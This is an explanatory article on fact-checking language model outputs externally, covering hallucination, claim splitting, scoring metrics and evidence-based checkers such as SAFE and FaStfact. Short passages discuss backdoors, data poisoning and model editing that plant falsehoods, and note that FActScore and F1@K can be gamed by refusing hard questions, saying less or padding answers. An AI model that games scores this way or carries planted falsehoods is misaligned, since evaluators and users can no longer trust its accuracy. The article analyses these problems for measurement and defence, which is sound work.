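# Independent fact-checking of language model outputs

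## What does it mean to check a language model's answers from outside?

Independent fact-checking of language model outputs means checking the accuracy of what a language model writes against evidence the model did not supply. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, like the ones inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. The checker can be a person, a conventional program or a second language model. The checker uses the finished text and the evidence, not the model's internal workings.

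### How a model comes to write something false

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for tools that detect false output, write the probability of a whole answer $A$ to a question $Q$ as a product of these steps:

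$$P_\theta(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j=k+1}^{k+a} P_\theta(q_j \mid q_{<j})$$

The first $k$ tokens are the question, and the next $a$ tokens are the answer. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The formula has no term for whether $A$ is true.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a language model is a neural network, made of layers of connected nodes, and that a weight is the strength of one connection. Training algorithms, rather than people, adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, first on a very large body of general material (pretraining) and then on more selective material that fits the model for use (post-training). The trained model contains no list of facts that a developer could proofread. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers acknowledge that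 they don't understand most of what a model does.

Language models learn to get spelling and grammar right almost always because these follow patterns, but many facts don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that nobody deliberately put into the model.

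Kalai and colleagues also proved that such errors would appear even if the training text contained none. Their proof relates generating text to sorting valid statements from errors using the model's own probabilities. The model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting, and for facts without a pattern the sorting is close to guesswork. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, but only because its output no longer resembles the training text, and pretraining optimises for that resemblance.

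Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give this grading as one reason hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art models, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work.

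Tone doesn't help readers much either, so they have to look outside an answer to know whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but as a way of telling right answers from wrong, hedging scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

### What the checker has to go on

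An external checker is a person, program or second model that judges an answer's accuracy using only the question, the answer's text and outside evidence, such as encyclopedia pages, search results or a database. It has no access to the model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to each token) or token probabilities. It typically pulls separate claims out of the answer, looks for evidence on each and gives a verdict. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out these three stages.

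Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, reduce the idea to one line:

$$p = D(y, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $y$ is a claim, $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of trusted evidence, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the claim is false. The paper calls this kind of checking "origin-agnostic" because the calculation is the same whether a human or a model wrote $y$.

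Other detectors do look inside the model. Li and colleagues sort detectors by access: white-box detectors use activations and other internal signals, gray-box detectors use token probabilities, and black-box detectors use only text. An external checker counts as black-box, but many black-box detectors are not external checkers. SelfCheckGPT puts the same question to the model several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. It uses no outside evidence, so it misses a false answer that the model gives every time. Su and colleagues call such a model "confidently wrong" and point out that internal signals often fail on it too. They also tested evidence-based detectors against detectors that rely on the model's own signals (internal numbers or repeated answers) on six sets of questions, and neither approach was best on all of them. Detectors using the model's own signals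 scored best on four sets for Llama-3.1-8B and three for Qwen2.5-14B, both fairly small open models, and evidence-based detectors scored best on the rest.

### True of the world, or faithful to a document

*Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies, describes evaluation as checking output against "provided evidence or reliable external sources". These are different tests, since a claim can be faithful to a supplied document without being true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected it is unfaithful to the article and, since the article is right, also false. If the article had given the wrong year, a summary that repeated that year would be faithful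 but false.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give exact definitions for the common case where a checker compares an answer with a short reference answer. Put in terms of sets, let $K$ be the claims in the answer, $S$ the claims that the reference supports, $C$ the claims that it contradicts, and $W$ the checkable specifics that are wrong. Each test flags the answer when its condition holds:

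$$\text{faithfulness test:}\quad K \not\subseteq S$$

$$\text{truth test:}\quad K \cap (C \cup W) \neq \varnothing$$

The faithfulness test flags an answer unless the reference supports every claim in it. The truth test flags an answer only if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is specific enough to verify and turns out to be false.

Suppose the question is who directed the western *Stagecoach*, and the reference reads "John Ford". The answer "John Ford" passes both tests. "Howard Hawks" fails both, and so does "John Ford, in 1949", because the film came out in 1939. The tests give different results for "John Ford, in 1939", which is true but fails a strict faithfulness test because the reference doesn't mention a year.

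Some researchers check outputs against a third standard, the training data. *HalluLens* (2025) uses "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, so a false statement that matches that data does not count. This definition excludes the errors that matter to someone worried about falsehoods planted in training documents, whereas a test of truth includes them.

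### Misses and false alarms

A checker can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judge 300 answers from the open model Llama-3-8B. A human annotator had found 134 of those answers false and 166 free of error. With instructions that asked about truth, the published error counts work out as follows:

| | Answer is false | Answer is true |
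|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | caught: 113 | false alarm: 15 |
| **Checker passes it** | miss: 21 | correct pass: 151 |

The detection rate is the share of false items that the checker flags, here 113 out of 134, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true items that it wrongly flags, here 15 out of 166, or 9%. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. The items here are whole answers, but the same arithmetic works for single claims.

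The same judge then checked the same answers under instructions that asked about faithfulness. Misses fell to 3 and false alarms rose to 70, which is a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 42% against the same human labels. Further trials with GPT-5-mini showed that the criterion caused the change, not the length or structure of the instructions. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion the checker applied. The human labels are also somewhat noisy. A second annotator labelled 300 of the study's 900 answers, and agreement with the first was strong but imperfect (0.81 after correcting for chance).

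A failed search can cause both errors. Su and colleagues describe a model that correctly named Taylor Momsen as Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The checker's search found nothing relevant, and it called the answer a hallucination, which is a false alarm. Another answer credited the theme from *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, when Barry De Vorzon wrote it. The search again found nothing useful, but this time the checker passed the answer. When given the right passage, the checker judged both answers correctly.

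### Audits and filters

How much these errors matter depends on what the checking is for. It can be an audit, which uses a sample of answers to estimate how often a model is wrong, or a filter, which checks every answer before it reaches the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many deployed systems already have filters that block harmful content, and a factual filter would run at the same stage.

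Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the checker has the truth-test rates above. Out of 1,000 answers it flags about 42 of the 50 false ones and about 86 of the 950 true ones. As a filter this is poor. Two flags in three land on a true answer, and eight false answers still get through. As an audit it is serviceable, because an auditor who knows both rates can correct for them. If $r$ is the share of answers flagged, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of answers that are really false is

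$$\pi = \frac{r - F}{D - F}$$

and this turns the 12.8% of answers flagged back into 5%. With 1,000 answers the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the auditor could say "somewhere between 2% and 8%". That assumes the two rates, measured on one set of answers, carry over to another, which is a big assumption.

Audits have a different problem. An auditor can ask the model any question and repeat it at will, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses, but there are far too many possible questions to ask them all. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests from outside are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. If somebody has altered one fact in a model, a thousand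 random questions will probably miss it. A filter at least checks the false answer when a user asks about that fact.

### Does the cause of the error matter?

People can deliberately make a model state falsehoods by editing its weights directly (model editing) or by slipping false documents into its training data (data poisoning). Training a model further, or compressing it so that it needs less computing power, can also unintentionally make it get things wrong that it used to get right.

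An external checker $D(y, \mathcal{E})$ takes a claim $y$ and some evidence $\mathcal{E}$ but not the model's weights, so its verdict doesn't depend on why the model made the claim. If an untouched model and a tampered one both write that Howard Hawks directed *Stagecoach*, a checker with the same evidence has no grounds for treating the two sentences differently. In principle, then, an external checker should catch a planted falsehood exactly as well as it catches a hallucination with the same wording.

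The argument is sound, but it covers only one sentence at a time. It doesn't show whether planted falsehoods resemble the hallucinations on which researchers measured their checkers. Planted falsehoods might concern more obscure subjects, where a search finds nothing, or the person who planted them might have tampered with the evidence too. A checker that is itself a language model might have learned the same falsehood. Whether the principle holds under those conditions has to be tested, starting with how real checkers break an answer into parts.

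## How is an answer broken into claims and scored?

Most external checkers split an answer into claims before they look anything up, because one verdict on a long answer is not very informative. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people review ChatGPT-written biographies. The average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so even a single sentence often can't be judged true or false as a whole.

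Graders also agree more when they score smaller units. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the same items against Wikipedia. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 to 0.84 on single claims and 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences.

Take a short answer with one mistake in it:

> The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, stands in Rome. It was built by Gustave Eiffel's company and is about 330 metres tall.

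It makes four claims:

1. The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889.
2. The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome.
3. The Eiffel Tower was built by Gustave Eiffel's company.
4. The Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall.

The second is false, because the tower is in Paris. The other three are true.

### Splitting the answer

Usually a language model splits the answer into claims by following written instructions, though a person can do it. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) give their model one sentence at a time, along with the user's question and the two sentences on either side. The model first picks out the part of the sentence that someone could check, then rewrites that part so that it makes sense alone. Next it notes any relation that the meaning depends on, such as cause, time or negation. Finally it splits the result into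 the smallest claims that keep those relations. It can also produce no claims, either because the sentence contains nothing checkable or because the nearby text doesn't make clear what the sentence refers to.

In the second sentence about the tower, the system replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" and drops "and", which adds no meaning worth keeping. This produces claims 3 and 4. Other systems split first and rewrite afterwards, or do both at once.

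Researchers have not agreed on how finely to split an answer. Magomere and colleagues ran two older sets of instructions on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.92 claims per item, and those of VeriScore, a checker from 2024, produced 8.33. A third system, DyDecomp, produced 1.66. The finest and coarsest splitters led to the worst final verdicts, both scoring about 66 out of 100 on a measure that gives supported and unsupported items equal weight. Magomere and colleagues' own splitter averaged 8.14 claims and scored 71.75, but they had trained it to suit the model that gave the verdicts.

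*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that studies conflict over whether splitting improves verdicts. It hypothesizes that splitting helps only when the checker has evidence for each separate claim and can label each one reliably.

Where the splitter stops dividing sentences also changes the score. If it left the first sentence about the tower whole, the answer would have three claims, two of them true, and would score 0.67 instead of 0.75. Published scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

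### Dropping what nobody can check

Suppose the answer had ended with "Everyone should see it once," which no evidence could prove or disprove. If the checker counted that sentence as a fifth claim and found no support for it, the score would fall from 3/4 to 3/5 even though the answer contained no new factual error.

FActScore and SAFE, a later checker that searches the web, both treat every claim as checkable. That is reasonable for biographies but not for most other writing, so Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built *VERISCORE*, which extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, repeats its definition of a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily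 match its score on another, such as answering long questions.

Claimify, the splitter in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies ambiguous sentences, which have several plausible readings and no context to decide between them. If a splitter picked one of the readings anyway, the fact-checker could test a claim the answer didn't make.

The filter can also discard checkable text by mistake, letting false claims through without a verdict. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, measured the share of sentences in three test sets that received a verdict from their checker. The average was 80.9% with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 93.6% with Qwen3-235B, a larger open model. A detection rate that covers only the sentences a checker examined therefore overstates how well the checker performs.

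### Making each claim stand alone

Before searching for evidence on the claim "It was built by Gustave Eiffel's company", a fact-checker has to replace "it" with a name. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation. Sometimes a name isn't enough. "John Ford was born in 1894" needs "the film director", because a seventeenth-century playwright had the same name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes that a rewritten claim should stand alone and add as little as possible to the original.

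The second criterion matters because added text can carry an error with it. Suppose a careless rewriter replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower in Rome". Claims 3 and 4 become:

- The Eiffel Tower in Rome was built by Gustave Eiffel's company.
- The Eiffel Tower in Rome is about 330 metres tall.

A strict checker rejects both, because Rome has no Eiffel Tower. The answer's one mistake now counts three times, and the score drops from 3/4 to 1/4. A lenient checker that looked only at the builder and the height would pass both claims and leave the score at 3/4. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) point out in *DnDScore* that once a rewriter has added context, the claim holds several facts, and it must be clear which of them the checker should judge. In their method, the checker judges the original small claim and treats the added text as context.

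Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the added details separate from the main claim. Each claim has a core of subject, relation and object, and any further details hang off it as qualifiers. The checker marks which part is wrong, and the score counts parts:

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported parts}}{\text{all parts}}$$

Identical parts count once, so in the careless version above, the two added copies of "in Rome" would merge into one wrong part. The original claim that the tower stands in Rome would still count as a second wrong part, so the answer would score 3/5, which is much closer to the right figure than 1/4.

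This format also helps with the opposite problem, where one claim contains several facts. VeriScore turns a sentence about France's population into a single claim containing the figure, the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails, whereas TriQua would fail the year and pass the rest. But the benefit so far is small. On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, depending on the model running it, and VeriScore's by 0.087 to 0.090.

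Rewriting can also hide a mistake in the answer. The splitter is usually a language model, so it can probably correct an error about where the Eiffel Tower is. If it writes "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris", the checker will find support for that claim and miss the original mistake. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against such silent corrections by telling the splitter to copy claims word for word. But strict copying would leave "it" in claim 3, so a system has to balance avoiding silent corrections against making each claim clear on its own.

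### Counting supported claims: FActScore

Once each claim has a verdict, the simplest score is factual precision, the share of the checked claims that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2023. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$, and a source of evidence $\mathcal{C}$ such as Wikipedia,

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } \mathcal{A}_y \text{ that } \mathcal{C} \text{ supports}}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}$$

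The denominator, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$, is the total number of claims in the list. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over all the prompts that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_x$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$. The answer about the tower has $f = 3/4 = 0.75$.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. The second assumption is odd, because in the example, putting the tower in the wrong country lowers the score by a quarter, and getting its height wrong would lower it just as much.

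In a 2023 human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. These models are long out of date, but two patterns in the results still matter for designing a check. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure, and all three models made more errors later in an answer. A test that uses only famous subjects or short answers will make a model look more accurate than it is.

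Irrelevant claims also count against a model, as the published percentages show. Of ChatGPT's results, 50.0% were supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals to answer. The reported 58.3% is 50.0/85.8, which leaves out the refusals but keeps irrelevant claims in the denominator.

FActScore excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. It can also raise its score by saying less. A response that says only "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" scores a perfect 1, even if the user asked about something else.

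### Rewarding quantity: F1@K

Jerry Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE in 2024, dealt with short answers by setting a target number of facts, $K$. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer and $N$ the number of unsupported ones. Precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

and the final score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

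$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If $S$ is 0, the score is 0. Recall here measures only how many supported facts the answer contains, not whether they are the ones the user needed.

The answer about the tower has $S = 3$ and $N = 1$, so $P = 0.75$. If the number of facts wanted is $K = 4$, recall and F1@K are also 0.75. With $K = 8$, the same answer's recall falls to 0.375 and its F1@K to 0.5.

Changing $K$ can also change which answer scores highest. The table compares the example with a one-fact answer and a long answer in which half the claims are wrong.

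| Answer | Precision | F1@1 | F1@4 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 3 true, 1 false (the Eiffel Tower answer) | 0.75 | 0.86 | **0.75** | 0.50 |
| 8 true, 8 false | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.67** |

Each answer ranks first at one value of $K$. Cautious answers score well when $K$ is small, but when $K$ is large, a long answer full of errors can rank above a short one that is mostly right.

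A bit of algebra shows how strong the pull towards length is. Until an answer reaches $K$ supported claims, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{K + S + N}$$

While an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. At $K = 8$ the answer about the tower scores 0.5, so adding any claim with a better than one-in-four chance of being true would raise its expected score. This is a milder form of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary benchmarks. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise any further and the incentive to pad disappears.

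Somebody therefore has to choose $K$, and no choice is neutral. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) follows VeriScore in setting $K$ to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area. If the other models' answers include more supported claims, $K$ goes up, and a model whose answers haven't changed can get a lower score. Liu and colleagues left recall out of TriQua partly because choosing $K$ is subjective.

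Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERIFACT* that a fixed $K$ is too low for complex questions and too high for simple ones. They instead use a list of reference facts for each question and define recall as the share of those facts that an answer covers. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, was asked why English wasn't the official language of the United States. Its answer had perfect precision but only 34% recall, because it confirmed that English wasn't the official language without explaining why.

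Reference lists depend on who writes them, though. GPT-4o's answers covered 77% of the facts on lists drawn from four language models, including GPT-4o itself. On other questions, where the lists came from popular Reddit answers, they covered 17%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also accounts for how important each fact is, whereas FActScore treats all facts as equally important.

### What splitting loses

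Splitters seldom invent claims. In a study by Bouchard and colleagues, two authors checked by hand 410 claims that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the source answer. Another 13 (3.2%) weren't self-contained, and the model missed three claims. Claimify did about as well, with 99% of its claims following from the source text. A faithful claim is one the answer made, whether or not it's true, so "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" would pass if the answer said it.

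The 410 claims came from biographies and from lists of facts about things like mountains and chemical elements, where one sentence rarely depends on another. Explanations are harder to split. For example, a splitter could turn "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, so Paris won the right to host that year's World's Fair" into two true claims, that the tower opened in 1889 and that Paris hosted the fair. The error is in the word "so", because the tower was built for the fair, but both claims would pass and the sentence would score 1.

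Splitting can also remove a claim's conditions. In an example from the VeriFact paper, an answer included the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's splitter kept the price drop but left out the condition about demand.

To see how common this is, Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's splitter took from answers to 14 ordinary user questions. The annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. Each answer also lost an average of 1.24 links of time or cause. This rate of damage is much higher than in the 410-claim check, but the answers were more complicated and the annotators also looked for missing conditions and comparisons, not just unclear references.

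VeriFact starts with SAFE's claims and repairs them. Three language models look for incomplete claims, and any problem that at least one of them finds is sent for repair. A simple text-matching program finds stretches of the answer that appear in none of the claims, and the models decide whether those words express time, cause or a condition. A model then completes the incomplete claims and writes new ones for the missing times, causes and conditions. For the sentence about the World's Fair, it would add a claim that Paris won the fair because of the tower, and a checker could then reject that claim. VeriFact doesn't look for lost contrasts, such as those marked by "although", because its designers found that the important omissions were mostly about time, cause and conditions.

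They tested it on answers that they had picked because SAFE's splitter handled them badly:

| Splitter | Incomplete claims | Missing links per answer | Human-written claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

GPT-4o judged these results and was also one of VeriFact's three repair models, which could have favoured VeriFact. But a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still left only 26.3% of claims incomplete, so any such bias can't explain most of the improvement.

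When people completed the claims by hand, 24.9% of them got a different verdict. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so the incomplete claims had made the models look more accurate than they were.

ElementCheck, from August 2026, avoids most of the splitting. It keeps each checkable sentence whole, replaces pronouns with what they refer to, and draws a graph of the connections the sentence states between things. In the first sentence about the tower, "Eiffel Tower" connects to "1889" and to "Rome". If everything in the graph is connected and no two things are more than three steps apart, the checker judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it judges each connection separately, using the full sentence as context. If it rejects none of the connections but can't settle some, it writes a new claim about the uncertain part and searches again.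 Both sentences about the tower are simple enough to judge whole, so one would fail and one would pass, for a score of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues scored each checker on three test sets by multiplying its accuracy by the share of sentences it covered. ElementCheck had the highest average score with each of the five language models they tried. With Qwen3-235B, it scored 65.9 and VeriScore scored 54.1. Part of that lead comes from covering more sentences. With GPT-4o-mini, on 2,468 sentences that both they and a third checker had covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported sentences from the rest (73.8% and 74.4%). ElementCheck was better only when the checkers also had to separate contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence (57.1% and 51.8%).

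Checking whole sentences also did not clearly beat the systems that repair their claims. With GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy at telling supported sentences from the rest was 68.8%, against 69.6% for VeriFact and 68.7% for DnDScore, and DnDScore did best on the three-way test. The main advantage of using whole sentences is that it takes fewer steps. It also keeps the "so" in the sentence about the World's Fair, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly helps with causal arguments that run over several sentences or paragraphs.

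## Where does the evidence come from, and how is a verdict reached?

After an answer is split into claims, the checker needs a source to compare each claim with. This is usually a fixed copy of an encyclopedia, a live web search, a document supplied with the answer, or a structured database. The hard cases are true claims that are missing from the source, because the checker can't distinguish them from invented ones on that evidence alone.

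| Source | What it covers | How fresh it is | What happens to a true claim it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encyclopedia | Subjects its editors thought notable | As old as the copy | The checker finds no support |
| Open web search | Almost anything public, of mixed quality | Hours or days old at best | No support, though a better query may find some |
| Supplied document | Only what is in the document | As old as the document | No support, which is the right result if the test is faithfulness |
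| Structured database | Only facts that fit its fields | As of the last update | No match, which a careless checker may treat as false |

Even Wikipedia has large gaps. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, using the links in each article as subjects for new ones. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects. An outdated copy can also cause errors. The Eiffel Tower grew from 324 to 330 metres in 2022, when engineers fitted a new antenna, so a strict checker with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia would reject the correct height.

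A web search fixes much of this, but some relevant pages are behind paywalls, some are unreliable, and somebody may have planted false ones.

A structured database, or knowledge graph, stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris). A program can then check "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" by looking up the tower's location, without the risk of misreading a passage. But it first has to match the claim's wording to the database's names and relations, and many claims, such as "Paris won the World's Fair because of the tower", have no matching relation. A missing entry is also evidence against a claim only if the list is known to be complete, as a list of US presidents is. Databases therefore suit narrow subjects with well-kept records, and at least one checker of medical answers uses one.

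### SAFE: searching the web for every claim

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues described in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, is the standard example of a checker that uses web search. According to the news site DailyAI, it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a small OpenAI model even then, and the team used it on answers to 2,280 prompts about 38 topics. It works in five steps, most of which The Decoder, another news site, sets out:

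1. Split the answer into individual facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone.
3. Decide whether the fact is relevant to the question, and set it aside if not.
4. Search Google for evidence on the fact, several times if necessary.
5. Judge from the search results whether they support the fact.

SAFE labels each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For the claim about the Eiffel Tower's builder, SAFE would classify the claim as relevant to a question about the tower, search for who built it, and check the claim against the results.

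Each of these steps is a separate request to a language model, and each can go wrong. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed by hand the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about kinds of knowledge, and judged 39 (68%) faulty. Many were repeats, and some were too vague to check, such as "There are two types of knowledge." The relevance test also discarded the definition of a priori knowledge, one of the answer's main points. This was a single answer on an abstract topic, so 68% is not SAFE's general failure rate.

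Wei and colleagues tested SAFE against crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system SAFE* reports that SAFE's ratings matched theirs on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking*. FavTutor reports that SAFE cost 20 times less than the crowd workers. The researchers called its performance "superhuman."

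These numbers show that the crowd workers were a poor standard. They and SAFE disagreed on 28% of the facts. If SAFE was right in about three quarters of those cases, the crowd workers were wrong on at least 21% of all the facts. SAFE's own accuracy depends on a number that the disagreements can't supply, which is the share $a$ of the agreed ratings that were correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.72\,a + 0.28 \times 0.76$$

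SAFE was right about 90% of the time if 95% of the agreed ratings were correct, and about 79% of the time if only 80% were. Agreed ratings can be wrong, because a person and a program that find the same mistaken web page will probably make the same error. The 76% is also somewhat uncertain, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight points either way.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises the field's claims, wrote on Twitter that "superhuman" here might just mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. The fair test would be against professional fact-checkers, as VentureBeat also points out. Wei and colleagues did establish a narrower but still useful result, that a cheap program can replace crowd workers on large batches of simple facts without an obvious loss of quality.

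### Better searches and longer reading

Later designers changed how the checker searches for evidence and how much of it the checker reads. SAGE, presented in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, revises its searches after assessing the results. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) takes a similar approach. It plans its queries, summarises the pages it finds, combines the evidence and searches again before giving a verdict. Running on Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for a good laptop, it was right on 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real-world claims. Earlier systems built on much larger models did worse.

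Checkers such as SAFE and VeriScore use only the snippet under each search result. Wan and colleagues found that these snippets averaged 24 words and often stopped mid-sentence. With so little text, a checker may be unable to reach a verdict on a claim that the linked page would have settled. Wan and colleagues' system, FaStfact, downloads the whole page, 7,054 words on average, and selects the passages whose words best match the claim.

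Reading whole pages is expensive, so FaStfact skips the search for claims it considers easy. The model that extracts the claims also labels each one from memory, choosing among "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant" and three less certain labels. FaStfact accepts the label without a search only if it is one of the three definite ones and the probability that the model gave it is above a set threshold:

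$$C = P_\theta(y \mid x) > \text{threshold}$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $y$ is the label, and $\theta$ is the set of weights of the checking model. FaStfact therefore uses the checking model's token probabilities, but not those of the model whose output it checks.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Rabbi Chaim Malinowitz. The model labelled "was an Orthodox Jewish rabbi" as supported with a confidence of 0.9, so the system didn't search for evidence on that claim. The model's confidence was only 0.2 for the claim that he died in 2023 and 0.5 for the name of his congregation, so the system searched the web for both. The pages it found refuted one claim and didn't contain enough evidence for the other.

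The shortcut worked well in that example, but it makes the check less independent. When FaStfact skips the search for a claim, it relies on the checking model's memory instead of outside evidence. If both models learned the same falsehood and the checker is confident of it, FaStfact will accept the claim without searching.

To compare checkers, Wan and colleagues had people correct the claims and verdicts for 400 long answers. They then ran each checker, including FacTool from 2023, with the same underlying model. The score is a version of F1@K in which people set $K$ separately for each answer. The score drops if an answer has too many supported claims or too few.

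| Who did the checking | Average score given to the answers | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.792 | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

The older checkers all scored the answers too high, and SAFE used nearly nine times as many tokens as FaStfact. FaStfact's average was nearly perfect partly by luck, because its errors mostly cancelled out. It scored biographies much too high (0.677 against 0.522 from people) and the other four kinds of question too low. People agreed with 92.9% of FaStfact's verdicts when choosing between supported, non-supported and irrelevant.

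The answer being checked can also influence the evidence. FaStfact uses the claim as the search query. A search for "Eiffel Tower in Rome" will favour pages that contain those words, perhaps about a replica or a restaurant, and a checker could mistake one of them for support. FactSearch, a checker built at the University of Liverpool (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026), writes two queries for each claim to reduce this bias.

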